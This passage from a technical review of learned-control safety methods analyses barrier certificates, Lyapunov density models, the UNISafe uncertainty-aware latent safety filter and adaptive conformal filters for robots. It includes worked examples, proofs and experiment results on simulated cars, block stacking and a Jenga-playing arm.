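The table shows the run times for both methods. Those for Vaisi and colleagues add their two stages.

| Method | System | State variables | Final boxes or cells | Time |
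|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaisi and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 25 | 9.5 s |
| Vaisi and colleagues | Bicycle | 3 | 125 | 18.3 s |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | Pendulum | 2 | 680 | 10.3 s |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | Linear system, predictive controller | 2 | 136 | 1.2 s |
| Samanipour and Poonawala | Linear system, predictive controller | 4 | 17,689 | 48 min |

These systems and networks are small. The barriers of Vaisi and colleagues had 20 and 10 hidden units, and the time their tracing step takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Samanipour and Poonawala's pendulum model had eight hidden units. Their two predictive-control examples used no learned model of the system, but the controllers made the closed loops piecewise affine.

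### From the model to the real system

Neither method depends on why the region was chosen, so an engineer can use the obstacle-free part of the data support. If a subset S of that region is certified, the guarantee for the model holds over an unbounded horizon. Both methods need regions with flat sides, so the engineer would have to fit boxes or similar shapes inside a support made of balls.

This is still a claim about the model, and the robot on the cambered road left an interval that was invariant under its model alone. In discrete time, a proof for the real system needs three additions:

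- The error bound ε must hold at every pair (x, π(x)) with x in S.
- The model's next state must satisfy h(g(x, π(x))) ≥ L_h ε for every x in S, so that an error of size ε cannot make h negative.
- The check for other islands must cover every state within ε of a predicted next state.

The smaller of the two intervals on the road meets the second condition, and the larger does not. For h = 1.25 − |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the policy u = −0.24x takes a robot from 1.25 to 1.2 under the model, where h is 0.05, exactly the required margin. For h = 1.5 − |x| and the policy u = −0.2x, a robot at 1.5 stays at 1.5, where h is zero, so the condition fails.

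Vaisi and colleagues' algorithm could include the margin by keeping a box only if the lower bound on h after one step is at least L_h ε. Samanipour and Poonawala's continuous-time method could include an equivalent margin by subtracting ‖pᵢ‖Δ from the barrier condition at each corner, where Δ bounds the error in the rate of change. The search remains a linear program if the error has a separate bound for each state variable.

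In Vaisi and colleagues' pendulum test, the search region already lay well inside the data. They fitted the network to 2,000 transitions from angles and angular velocities up to π/4, and searched for an invariant set only up to π/6. They did not bound the network's error, so the certificate does not extend from the network to the pendulum itself.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, avoid the model altogether. They assume a known Lipschitz constant L for the real dynamics and exact recordings of single steps. They connect the recorded states into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and make h affine on each. With the sign reversed to match the other methods, h has a fixed negative value everywhere outside the triangles. At each corner of a triangle, some recorded control must give

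h(next x) > γ h(x) + b L c,

where b limits the slope of h, c is the triangle's diameter, and γ ≥ 0 may differ between triangles. The last term covers the unrecorded states inside the triangle. Small triangles are needed only where the condition is tight, so the method can use fewer recordings than one that covers the whole region evenly. It finds only sets whose boundary the system moves strictly inwards from, and Strong and colleagues tested it on two-dimensional systems.

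At the edge of the data, h may drop abruptly to its outside value, and the slope limit b does not cover that drop. The theorem therefore also requires h to be negative at every state whose next state lies outside the triangles. Recordings can confirm this only at the recorded states. Suppose h is 1 throughout the triangles and every recorded step ends inside them. The slope is then zero, so with γ below 1 the inequality holds at every corner, but a robot starting between two recordings might still leave the triangles. Requiring h to reach its negative outside value at the outermost recordings would remove the drop, and the slope limit would then also cover such robots.

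## Lyapunov density models: staying where the data are dense, forever

A barrier function certifies one region, and someone has to decide where the data end before training starts. The *Lyapunov density model* (LDM) of Kang and colleagues postpones that decision by assigning a number to every state-control pair. An engineer can then pick any density threshold. The pairs whose numbers lie below a matching cutoff form the largest set in which the system can stay at or above that density forever.

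A limit on density alone is not enough to keep the system near its training data, because a familiar action can lead to a state where no action is familiar. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, calls such states *irrecoverable*.

### A trap just beyond the horizon

A planner that looks several steps ahead and requires every planned state-action pair to have a density of at least c can still end up below that density later. Kang and colleagues prove that this can happen for any finite horizon, even if the planner knows the dynamics and the data distribution perfectly.

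Their robot lives on the integers. Its control u is also an integer, its next state is x + u, and it earns a reward of u at each step, so it wants to go right. For a planner that looks ten steps ahead, the data could be distributed like this:

| State | Recorded controls | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −9 | one step left | 1/22 at each state |
| −10 | stay | 1/22 |
| 0 to 9 | one step right | 1/22 at each state |
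| 10 | 1,000 different controls | 1/22,000 each |

Let the threshold c be 1/22. Starting from 0, a plan of ten steps to the right uses only state-control pairs that meet the threshold, so the planner takes the first step. The problem first appears at state 1, where a ten-step plan includes a move from state 10, and no control there is dense enough. By then the robot can't avoid state 10, because the only recorded control at each state from 1 to 9 is another step right. It ends up at 10, where the data density is a thousand times lower than the threshold.

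An eleven-step horizon would have avoided this trap, but an eleven-step planner fails in the same construction with one more state on each side. Kang and colleagues note that planners with learned models often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, because longer plans take more computation and accumulate more prediction error.

The robot could have walked left to −10 and stayed there forever at density 1/22. A planner would have found that route if every plan had to end in an invariant set. But the planner first needs an invariant set among the dense pairs, and an LDM provides one.

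### The worst density on the best route

Let P(x, u) be the density of the data and E(x, u) = −log P(x, u), so that rare pairs have a high E. The LDM is

G(x₀, u₀) = min over u₁, u₂, … of { max over t ≥ 0 of E(xₜ, uₜ) }.

G is the highest E the system meets if it starts with control u₀ and then chooses all later controls to keep that maximum as low as possible. At state 0 on the integer line, E is log 22 = 3.09 for both directions. G is also 3.09 for the step left, but it is log 22,000 = 10.0 for the step right.

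Separating the present pair from everything that follows gives

G(x, u) = max{ E(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }.

This equation implies that G is never less than E and that, if a best control exists, some next control u′ keeps G from rising. For a threshold c, let D_c be the set of pairs with density at least c and S_c the set of pairs with G ≤ −log c.

S_c lies inside D_c, and from any pair in S_c the system can stay in S_c for ever.

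For the proof, take a pair (x, u) in S_c. Since E(x, u) ≤ G(x, u) ≤ −log c, its density is at least c, so the pair lies in D_c. Some next control u′ gives G(f(x, u), u′) ≤ G(x, u) ≤ −log c, so the next pair is in S_c too. Repeating the argument covers every later step. ∎

S_c is also the largest set with this property. If the system can start from a pair and stay in D_c forever, then some sequence of controls keeps E at or below −log c at every step. G is therefore at most −log c for that pair, so the pair is in S_c.

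The name comes from Lyapunov functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues needed one that decreases at every step, whereas a controller only has to keep G from rising, so the system can move among dense pairs without settling anywhere. If the system cannot move at all, G equals E.

The definition includes no obstacles or goal. The unsafe set is only the unsupported region, and the planner that uses G as a constraint handles the task. An engineer could add physical hazards by setting E to infinity at every hazardous state. S_c would then be the largest set of pairs from which the system can avoid both the hazards and the unsupported region forever.

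### Computing G, and the role of the data collector

Kang and colleagues compute G by starting with G₀ = E and repeating the update

Gₖ₊₁(x, u) = max{ E(x, u), γ min over u′ of Gₖ(f(x, u), u′) }.

The discount γ is 1 for now. The procedure closely resembles *value iteration* in reinforcement learning, which updates the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the best value available at the next state. Here a maximum replaces the sum, and lower values are better.

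Each round extends the lookahead by one step. On the integer line, at state 9, the first round raises the value of stepping right to 10.0, because every pair at state 10 has that value. The second round raises the value of stepping right at state 8, and the tenth raises it at state 0. A ten-step plan has only as much lookahead as nine rounds.

How much of a dense region remains after these updates depends on how the controls in the data were chosen. Kang and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional system that spirals away from the origin unless a control pushes it back. In one data set, the states are spread evenly and the controls are random with an average of zero. The densest state-control pairs therefore have controls near zero, which let the system drift away. At a high density threshold, only a very small region around the origin remains. In another data set, a noisy stabilising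 controller chose the controls, and most of the dense region remains. With exact dynamics and a grid of about four million pairs, the computation took about a minute on a laptop.

The cambered road shows the same effect, if we ignore model error. Suppose the dense pairs cover offsets x up to 1 metre, with steering commands within 0.05 of zero. The slope increases the offset by a fifth at each step, so the robot can stay among these pairs only if it starts within 0.25 metres of the centre. Now suppose the commands lie within 0.05 of −0.24x instead. The dense region has the same area, but the robot can stay in it from any offset up to 1 metre.

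### Learning G from recordings

In practice f and P are unknown. Kang and colleagues estimate the density with a *normalising flow*, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into that of the data, so it can compute the density at any pair (x, u). A second network learns G from recorded transitions, using the recorded next state in place of f(x, u), so it needs no dynamics model. A third network learns to choose the control with the lowest G.

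Minimizing G tends to pick controls for which the network underestimates G. This is model exploitation, the same problem the Lyapunov density model is meant to prevent. To counter it, the training adds a penalty that raises G at controls the data do not contain.

The paper also bounds the error of the learned G. Let ε_fit be the largest average fitting error in any round, where the average weights each pair by its share of the data. After K rounds, the average error is at most

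R ε_fit / (1 − γ) + γᴷ · max |E − G*|,

where G* is the exact discounted solution for the learned density. The second term comes from the starting guess and fades with more rounds. The first adds up the fitting errors of all rounds and multiplies them by R, the *recoverability*. Kang and colleagues define R as the largest factor by which the density can rise from the start of a trajectory to any later point on it.

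That definition does not fit the proof. Each update copies errors from later pairs back to earlier ones. A large error at a rarely recorded pair hardly affects the average until an update copies it to a common pair. The effect on the average therefore depends on how much of the data leads into a pair, compared with how much lies at the pair itself.

For example, suppose 99.9% of the data lie at a pair A, which always leads to a pair B, where the system stays. The density never rises, so R = 1. If every round overestimates G at B by 1, ε_fit is only 0.001, and with γ = 0.9 the formula gives a bound of 0.01 on the final average error. But the overestimate at B raises G at A by at least 0.9, so the average error is at least 0.89. Replacing R with a ratio based on the inflow of data would give a valid bound, but that ratio can be very large.

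### What a discount does to "for ever"

A discount below 1 makes training more stable. On the integer line, staying at −10 leads back to the same pair, so without a discount its update is G ← max{3.09, G}. If a fitting error raises the value to 4, no later update lowers it. With γ = 0.99, the value falls by 1% per round until it is back at 3.09. An update that shrinks old errors this way is called a *contraction*. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the same reason for discounting when robots learn safety values.

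The price is a weaker guarantee. The discounted G is the best achievable maximum of γᵗE(xₜ, uₜ), so densities far in the future count for less. If G ≤ −log c at the start, it follows only that some sequence of controls achieves

log P(xₜ, uₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ log c.

For a threshold log density of −5, the guaranteed floor sinks as follows, before any allowance for errors in the density or in G:

| Discount | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
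|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.999 | −5.05 | −5.26 | −5.53 |
| 0.99 | −5.53 | −8.26 | −13.7 |
| 0.9 | −14.3 | −970 | −188,000 |

With a discount of 0.99, the density at step 100 may be nearly 6,000 times lower than the threshold. The lower density also allows larger errors in predicted rewards. To bound the gap between planned and actual rewards, Kang and colleagues assume that the error in a predicted reward is at most a constant divided by √P, which is 12 times the constant at a log density of −5 and more than 900 times the constant at −13.7.

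The invariance proof fails too, because the lowest G at the next step can be as high as 5/0.99 = 5.05, which is over the limit. Kang and colleagues point out that replanning renews the guarantee whenever the controller commits to an action. But this requires a control that passes the test, and with a discount there may be none.

The discounted sets even depend on the units. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100 and adds 4.6 to every E. Without a discount, G also rises by 4.6 and the sets stay the same.

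Reach-avoid methods can escape this problem because only the sign of the margin they discount matters, and multiplying by γᵗ does not change the sign. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves that its discounted function still identifies exactly the states that can reach the target safely. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) compares a learned discounted function with an undiscounted reference on a simple reaching task and finds that their values differ but their boundaries closely match. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the discounted set can be smaller than the true set but always lies inside it, and approaches it as γ tends to 1.

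A discount can also err in the unsafe direction. Seo and colleagues compute their filter's safety value from

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(next x) },

where ℓ is negative in the failure set. Suppose γ = 0.9, ℓ is 1 at the present state, and the best next state has V = −0.1, which means that failure is unavoidable. Then V = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.01, so the present state counts as barely safe. Their filter steps in while V is still slightly positive, which reduces this risk, and the discrepancy vanishes as γ tends to 1.

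An LDM for one fixed threshold could use the same trick as the reach-avoid methods and discount E + log c instead of E. The resulting set would be exact, but engineers would need a new model for every threshold. Every recoverable pair would also have a value of exactly zero, which would leave no margin for fitting errors.

The simplest solution is to set γ to 1 and accept that old errors may persist. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2026) includes this case when it tests discounted approximations of an invariant set, although the contraction guarantee no longer applies. Kang and colleagues give an undiscounted bound for systems in which E and G nearly coincide after a limited number of steps, as may happen in a stable system. The floor then stays constant over time, but the bound still uses R and divides the fitting error by c. The division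 is needed because the error at a single pair can be much larger than the average. At a log density of −5, an average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 1.48 at one pair.

### Hopping, landing and insulin

Kang and colleagues tested LDMs on three simulated tasks. A one-legged robot had to hop to a target position, a spacecraft had to land on a pad, and a controller had to keep a diabetic patient's blood glucose near a set level.

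| Task | State variables | Controls | Recorded transitions | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 12 | 3 | 8.5 million | 1 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 | 1.65 million | 1 |
| Blood glucose | 2 | 1 | 1 million | 0.9 |

In each task, a planner with a learned dynamics model sampled at least a thousand random controls and applied the most promising one that satisfied a constraint. If none did, a learned backup policy took over. One version of the planner limited G, another limited E alone, and a third limited the disagreement among five dynamics models. A fourth version had no constraint.

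The planner with the LDM performed best on all three tasks when each method used its best threshold. The density and ensemble constraints also helped, while the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. However, all the planners looked only one step ahead, and a density constraint is weakest at that horizon. The integer line example shows that a density constraint can fail even with a longer horizon, but the experiments do not show how much a longer horizon would have reduced the LDM's advantage on these tasks.

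The hopper's behavior depended heavily on the threshold. With a permissive threshold, it exploited errors in its model and fell over. With a medium one, it hopped to the target. With the strictest, it stood still, which kept it in the data but did not accomplish the task. Kang describes the threshold as a way for the user to trade protection against model error for flexibility, but the theory provides no rule for choosing it.

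Kang and colleagues found no clearly objective way to measure whether the runs stayed in the training data, so they counted task failures instead, such as a fall or a dangerous glucose level. They reasoned that the training data come mostly from states where nothing has failed. But a robot can leave the data without falling, and it can fall from a well-recorded state if the model is wrong there. The failure rate therefore measures physical safety more directly than it measures what the theorem guarantees.

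In the hopper and lander experiments, the LDM also received some information about physical danger. Before training G, the researchers labelled the points where recorded runs had ended early as having very low density, whatever the flow model estimated. The density baseline used the flow model's estimates directly, so these labels may explain part of the LDM's lead. They cannot explain its lead on the glucose task, which had no such labels. But that task used a discount of 0.9, which makes the theoretical floor almost meaningless after a few dozen steps.

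### What later researchers kept

Castañeda and colleagues call the LDM a notable exception among density methods because most others do not consider whether the system can stay within the data over a long time. They also note that it had not been extended to camera images in a learned latent space. Their own barrier functions work in that setting, but without the LDM's min-max update and its invariance proof.

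Seo and colleagues object that earlier methods for staying in the data either count only safe trajectories as in-distribution or lack a calibrated threshold. The second objection applies to the LDM, whose best threshold was found only by trying several. In their own tests, Seo and colleagues preferred ensemble disagreement to the alternatives, which included density estimates.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps the LDM's update and invariant sets but replaces the data density with an *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair in a learned model. The agent simulates several runs, selects segments that satisfy the Lyapunov condition, and uses them as a prompt for its next actions, without retraining. This reduced safety costs and failures by up to a factor of two on standard simulated benchmarks.

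The invariance claim is weaker than in the original. Han and colleagues require G to be at least γ times its expected best next value, with γ below 1, and conclude that G cannot increase. But this condition lets G rise by a factor of 1/γ at each step, as with the discounted LDM, and because it bounds only an average over random outcomes, it does not limit any single run. The occupancy also comes from imagined runs, so a model that wrongly predicts a return to familiar states, as the world models in *Biased Dreams* did, could make a dangerous action look well supported.

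*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) pursues the same aim without an invariant set. The method compares a robot arm's latent state with the nearest state in a set of expert demonstrations. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it uses a learned dynamics model to steer the next actions back towards the demonstrations. Sun and Song train that model on the expert data and on the policy's own imperfect attempts, so its training data include some of the states from which the arm must recover. The success rate rose from 27% with plain imitation to 39% on a simulated tool-hanging task, and from 68% to 85% on an object-transport task.

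This correction starts only after the arm has strayed. That is often good enough on a tabletop, where an arm can usually retrace its path, but it would not have helped the robot on the integer line, which had no recorded way back after its first step to the right.

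## A robot arm whose filter avoids uncertain predictions: UNISafe

Sun and Song's method corrects an arm once it has strayed from its demonstrations. Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe to act earlier, while the arm can still return by a familiar route. UNISafe counts an unfamiliar prediction as a failure, like a collision, and estimates the states from which the robot can still avoid both. In the hardest test, a robot arm plays Jenga, pulling a block out of a wooden tower and placing it on top. A tower can fall in more ways than anyone can record, so the filter has to prevent collapses that are missing from its training data.

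### A safety value learned from camera images

UNISafe extends the *latent safety filter* introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). Such a filter combines a world model, whose *encoder* turns camera images into the latent state z, with a *failure classifier*, which gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z) that is negative for a failure. The classifier learns from recordings in which every moment is labeled safe or failed, because an equation that identifies a failure such as a collapsing tower from pixels is hard to write.

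From these parts the researchers compute a safety value V, which satisfies the Bellman equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of V(next z) }.

The equation takes the smaller of the current margin and the best value available at the next step. V(z) is therefore the worst margin on the best route from z, and it is negative if failure is unavoidable. A high margin later on the route cannot make up for a low one earlier. The same is true in the Lyapunov density model, which uses the same construction with the sign reversed.

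A network learns V from imagined runs of up to 20 steps for a simulated car and up to 30 for a robot arm. Training uses the discounted form of the equation, but the final discount is 0.9999, so discounting introduces little error.

While the robot is moving, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed control. If V at that state is above a small margin δ, the filter allows the control. Otherwise the filter applies a *fallback* control, the one that leads to the highest V.

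This works well when the world model is good. In the original paper's test on a simulated car, an exact controller could avoid failure from all 250 starting states. The image-based filter avoided failure from 240 of them, and a filter that received the car's true state avoided it from 246.

### Uncertainty as a second kind of failure

When the world model is wrong, V inherits the mistake, as with the imagined car that jumped out of the purple rectangle. UNISafe therefore attaches a second number d to each latent state, which measures the model's uncertainty about the transition that led there. The margin becomes

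ℓ⁺(z, d) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(θ − d) },

where θ is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive constant that sets the scale. The new margin is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if d exceeds θ. This is the augmented unsafe set A⁺ expressed as the sign of a function. Whether a transition is supported depends on both a state and a control, but because d is stored with the next state, the Bellman equation can treat it as a property of that state.

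The table shows what happens to an imagined jump if θ and κ are both 1:

| Imagined moment | ℓ(z) | d | θ − d | ℓ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Just after the jump | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| One step later | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The worst margin on this run is 0.8 using the classifier alone, so the run looks safe. Adding the uncertainty term lowers it to −0.4, and it can't rise again even if the run later returns to states like those in the training data.

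The network for V does not need d as an input, because d does not affect what happens next. During operation, the filter allows a proposed control only if its uncertainty does not exceed θ and V at the predicted next state is above δ. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

When even the fallback leads to a transition with d above θ, Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for help. In the Jenga setup, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold when the colour of the target block changed, and the filter kept working. Larger changes to the scene made the arm stop. Unlike a drone in flight, an arm at a table can stop safely at almost any moment.

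### Measuring disagreement

To compute d, the researchers train an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The spread covers randomness in the system itself. If a block slips unpredictably, every network should predict a wide spread, and that alone is no sign of missing data. The score, called the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

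d = H(average of the K predictions) − average of the K values of H,

where H = −log ∫p² measures how spread out a distribution p is. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and d is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the average is much more spread out than any single curve, and d is large.

For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, the formula reduces to

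d = log 2 − log(1 + e^{−Δ²/4s²}).

This gives 0.12 when the means are one standard deviation apart, 0.38 at two and 0.67 at four. The upper limit is log 2 (about 0.69) for two networks and log 10 (about 2.3) for ten.

The score is less reliable when the networks predict very different amounts of noise. If the two means are five units apart but the standard deviations are 0.01 and 1, the formula gives −0.93, which is lower than the score for perfect agreement. This can happen because the H of a mixture can be lower than the average H of the two distributions in it, which is not true of the more common Shannon entropy. Seo and colleagues chose H because it allows an exact formula that is fast enough to use on a moving robot.

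Each network receives both the latent state and the control, so the score can flag the imagined jump itself as well as where the car lands.

The ensemble consists of small networks separate from the world model. Training several copies of the world model instead would take a lot of computation and be less stable, since each copy would be learning its latent states and its predictions at the same time. The researchers acknowledge that, with a separate ensemble, the small networks may make similar predictions even where the world model is wrong.

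### Calibrating the threshold

If θ is too low, the filter blocks ordinary actions, and if it is too high, unfamiliar ones pass. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction:

1. Hold back N recorded runs from training.
2. Compute d for every transition in these runs.
3. For each run, find the value that 95% of its transitions do not exceed.
4. Sort the N values and set θ to the one at position 0.95(N + 1), rounded up.

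For the simulated car, N is 500, so θ is the 476th smallest value. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so its value is at most θ with a probability of at least 476/501, or just over 95%. So with a probability of at least 95%, at least 95% of the transitions in a familiar run stay within the threshold. The method ranks whole runs because consecutive transitions depend on one another, so the argument about equal chances would not hold for individual transitions.

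Using each run's maximum in the third step would require every transition in a run to stay within the threshold θ. The researchers found that this made θ so high that many unfamiliar transitions went undetected. Under the looser rule they used instead, up to about 10% of familiar transitions may exceed θ, because the two 5% allowances add up.

The guarantee limits how often the filter flags familiar runs, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. A detector that returned random numbers would also satisfy the guarantee, even though it would flag unfamiliar transitions no more often than familiar ones. The recordings by definition contain no unfamiliar transitions, so they provide no data for calibrating a miss rate.

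The calibration also does not match how the filter uses θ. The calibration accepts a familiar run of 100 steps with five flagged transitions as normal, but the Bellman equation treats a single flagged transition as a failure. If the robot has no alternative route, V is negative from the start of that run, so the filter can be much more cautious than you would expect from the 5% figures.

For Jenga, the researchers had only 30 calibration runs and used 10% allowances. The resulting 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets they might have collected. For any one set of 30 runs, the true figure has about a 4% chance of being below 80%.

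### Results on a simulated car

In the first test, the car fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres from a centre line. It never does so in the 1,000 training runs, so the filter has to infer the whole failure region from disagreement. Seo and colleagues compared the filter's classifications with the exact solution computed on a grid, then repeated the comparison with the threshold raised and lowered by 0.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of safe and unsafe states classified correctly.

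| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% | 0.90 |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% | 0.71 |

Lowering the threshold makes the filter classify some safe states as unsafe, but raising it makes the filter miss more than half of the unsafe ones. The calibrated threshold comes close to the best result on both kinds of error, although the theorem does not guarantee this. It worked because the ensemble's scores for familiar and unfamiliar transitions were far enough apart.

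The test also suits the method, because the unfamiliar region it has to find is the failure region. In a second test, the two regions differ. The car must avoid a disc in the middle of a square, and it can do so by driving out of the square, where it is safe but the model has no data. The filter would have treated this escape as a failure, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty term outside the square. A real robot would rarely have such information.

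In this second test they also varied how much unsafe behavior the training data contained. They always used 1,000 safe expert runs and added different numbers of random runs, some of which hit the disc. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Random runs added | Known failures only | Known failures and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
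| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The uncertainty term helps most when the data contain few failures, and it makes no difference once they contain enough. With 50 random runs, the researchers ran the fallback policy from about 10,000 safe starts. The car avoided the disc 97% of the time with the uncertainty term and 98% without it. But in 181 difficult starts with the car heading for the disc, the term raised the success rate from 63% to 82%.

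### Plucking a block from a stack

In the next test, a simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe. Each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
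| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with a simpler disagreement score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halves the failure rate and completes the most tasks. The variant in the last row measures how much the networks' average predictions differ, without separating missing data from randomness in the system. It fails slightly less often than UNISafe, but a difference of two percentage points in 1,000 runs could be chance, and it leaves more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. A filter that never let the arm move would have no failures, so the failure rate means little without knowing how many tasks were completed.

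Even with UNISafe, one run in five fails. The filter replaces more than a third of all actions, which is a lot for a component that should interfere only when necessary.

Seo and colleagues repeated the test with other task policies, including Diffusion Policy, which imitates demonstrations, and LOMPO, which learns from recorded data and subtracts a penalty for disagreement from its reward. They also ran a harder version of the test in which the blocks vary in size, weight and friction.

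| Task policy | Version | Failure, no filter | Failure, known failures only | Failure, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| LOMPO | Normal | 63% | not tested | 26% | 33% |
| Original policy | Hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Diffusion Policy | Hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |
| LOMPO | Hard | 95% | not tested | 36% | 23% |

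With Diffusion Policy, the filter that treated only labelled failures as unsafe caused more failures than it prevented. Its fallback maximises V, so the filter is itself prone to model exploitation and tends to choose controls whose safety the model overestimates.

The LOMPO rows help compare penalizing departure from the training data with treating it as a safety violation. LOMPO penalizes disagreement, but its policy still failed in most runs. Adding UNISafe, which sets a hard limit on the same kind of disagreement, cut the failures by more than half. The comparison is imperfect because UNISafe also learns from labelled failures and the researchers tried only one penalty weight.

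### Jenga with a real arm

For the hardware test, the world model was trained on 720 runs, of which 480 were successful, 90 ended in collapse and 150 were random movements that did not touch the tower. A person then steered the arm by remote control. The filter allowed the careful tilting and pulling that the game requires but intervened when the person made erratic movements.

Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 recorded runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. The gap was much larger than in simulation, even though the researchers gave the weaker filter a higher margin δ to help it intervene in time.

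However, a replay does not react to the filter's corrections as a person would. The test shows that UNISafe can interrupt a collapse, but none of the 50 runs was a success, so it does not show how often UNISafe would spoil a good move. The blocks were also arranged in nearly the same way every time. UNISafe would treat a differently built tower as unfamiliar and stop the arm.

### Errors the threshold cannot reveal

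Seo and colleagues say that UNISafe does not guarantee a zero failure rate. The conformal prediction guarantee covers only the detector's false alarms, and predictions that the detector classifies as familiar can still be wrong. No theorem covers the learned value V or the fallback. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur.

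UNISafe also has no counterpart to the error bound ε. It computes V from predictions without widening them to allow for model error. The check on the cambered road that ignored model error did the same, and it certified too wide an interval. The margin δ makes the filter act slightly before V reaches zero, but its size is not based on a measured model error.

Small errors can also accumulate without triggering an alarm. Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that assume disagreement remains informative over a long imagined run. They tested this assumption on world models of the same type, using 50-step runs. When the runs started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the predicted body positions moved increasingly far from the true ones. UNISafe keeps a record of even a single flagged jump, but this doesn't help if no step is flagged. New camera images limit the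 errors by correcting the latent state as the robot moves, but they cannot correct V, which the network learned from imagined runs.

A related weakness appeared when Cao and Bansal added a slippery zone to a Dubins car test and the networks all made the same wrong predictions. Their second test showed the opposite problem in a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers created a mismatch between the model and the world by delaying the camera images or changing the model's time step. UNISafe had the fewest failures of the filters compared, but it often left the task unfinished because its score kept crossing the threshold and the fallback kept taking over, which stalled the arm.

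In both tests the threshold was fixed before the robot started, and nothing that happened afterwards could change it.

### Filters that learn from their own errors

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, object that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar places that are safe. Their method, ACoFi, sets no boundary around the data and instead adjusts the filter during the run. It forecasts the safety value of each action, compares the forecast with the value after the next camera image, and records any overestimate. The filter then requires a safety margin large enough to cover most of the recorded errors.

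*Adaptive conformal inference* decides how many errors "most" should be. If α is the share of misses the user accepts, the working share αₜ changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss lowers αₜ and so widens the next margin, while each success narrows it slightly. The rule does not require new data to resemble old data. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

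(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ),

if αₜ starts at α. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the values in the paper's car experiment, this is 17/T. A run of 600 steps may therefore have misses in up to 23% of its steps, and a run of 100 steps in up to 37%. Nothing prevents the misses from coming together just before a crash. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee.

In a simulated driving task with obstacles, a car using a filter with a fixed threshold spent an average of 140 out of 1,000 steps in states with an unsafe value. ACoFi reduced this to 20 at its strictest setting, but the car reached fewer goals, 0.80 per run instead of 1.16. A state counted as unsafe if its learned value was too low, so these step counts depend on the same function whose accuracy is in question.

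Cao and Bansal found that in their slippery zone, ACoFi's recorded error stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. The forecast and the later value both came from a network trained on the same wrong model, so they agreed. Cao and Bansal's own filter instead measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image. It uses the same adaptive rule to turn recent distances into a radius, and evaluates the action by the lowest V within that radius. In the slippery zone, the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

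The hardware experiment replayed recorded throws on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe still rescued many throws because the violent movement was unfamiliar. With delayed camera images, UNISafe rescued twice as many throws as the best older filter. Its uncertainty score stayed below the threshold in this case, because the delayed images still showed familiar scenes.

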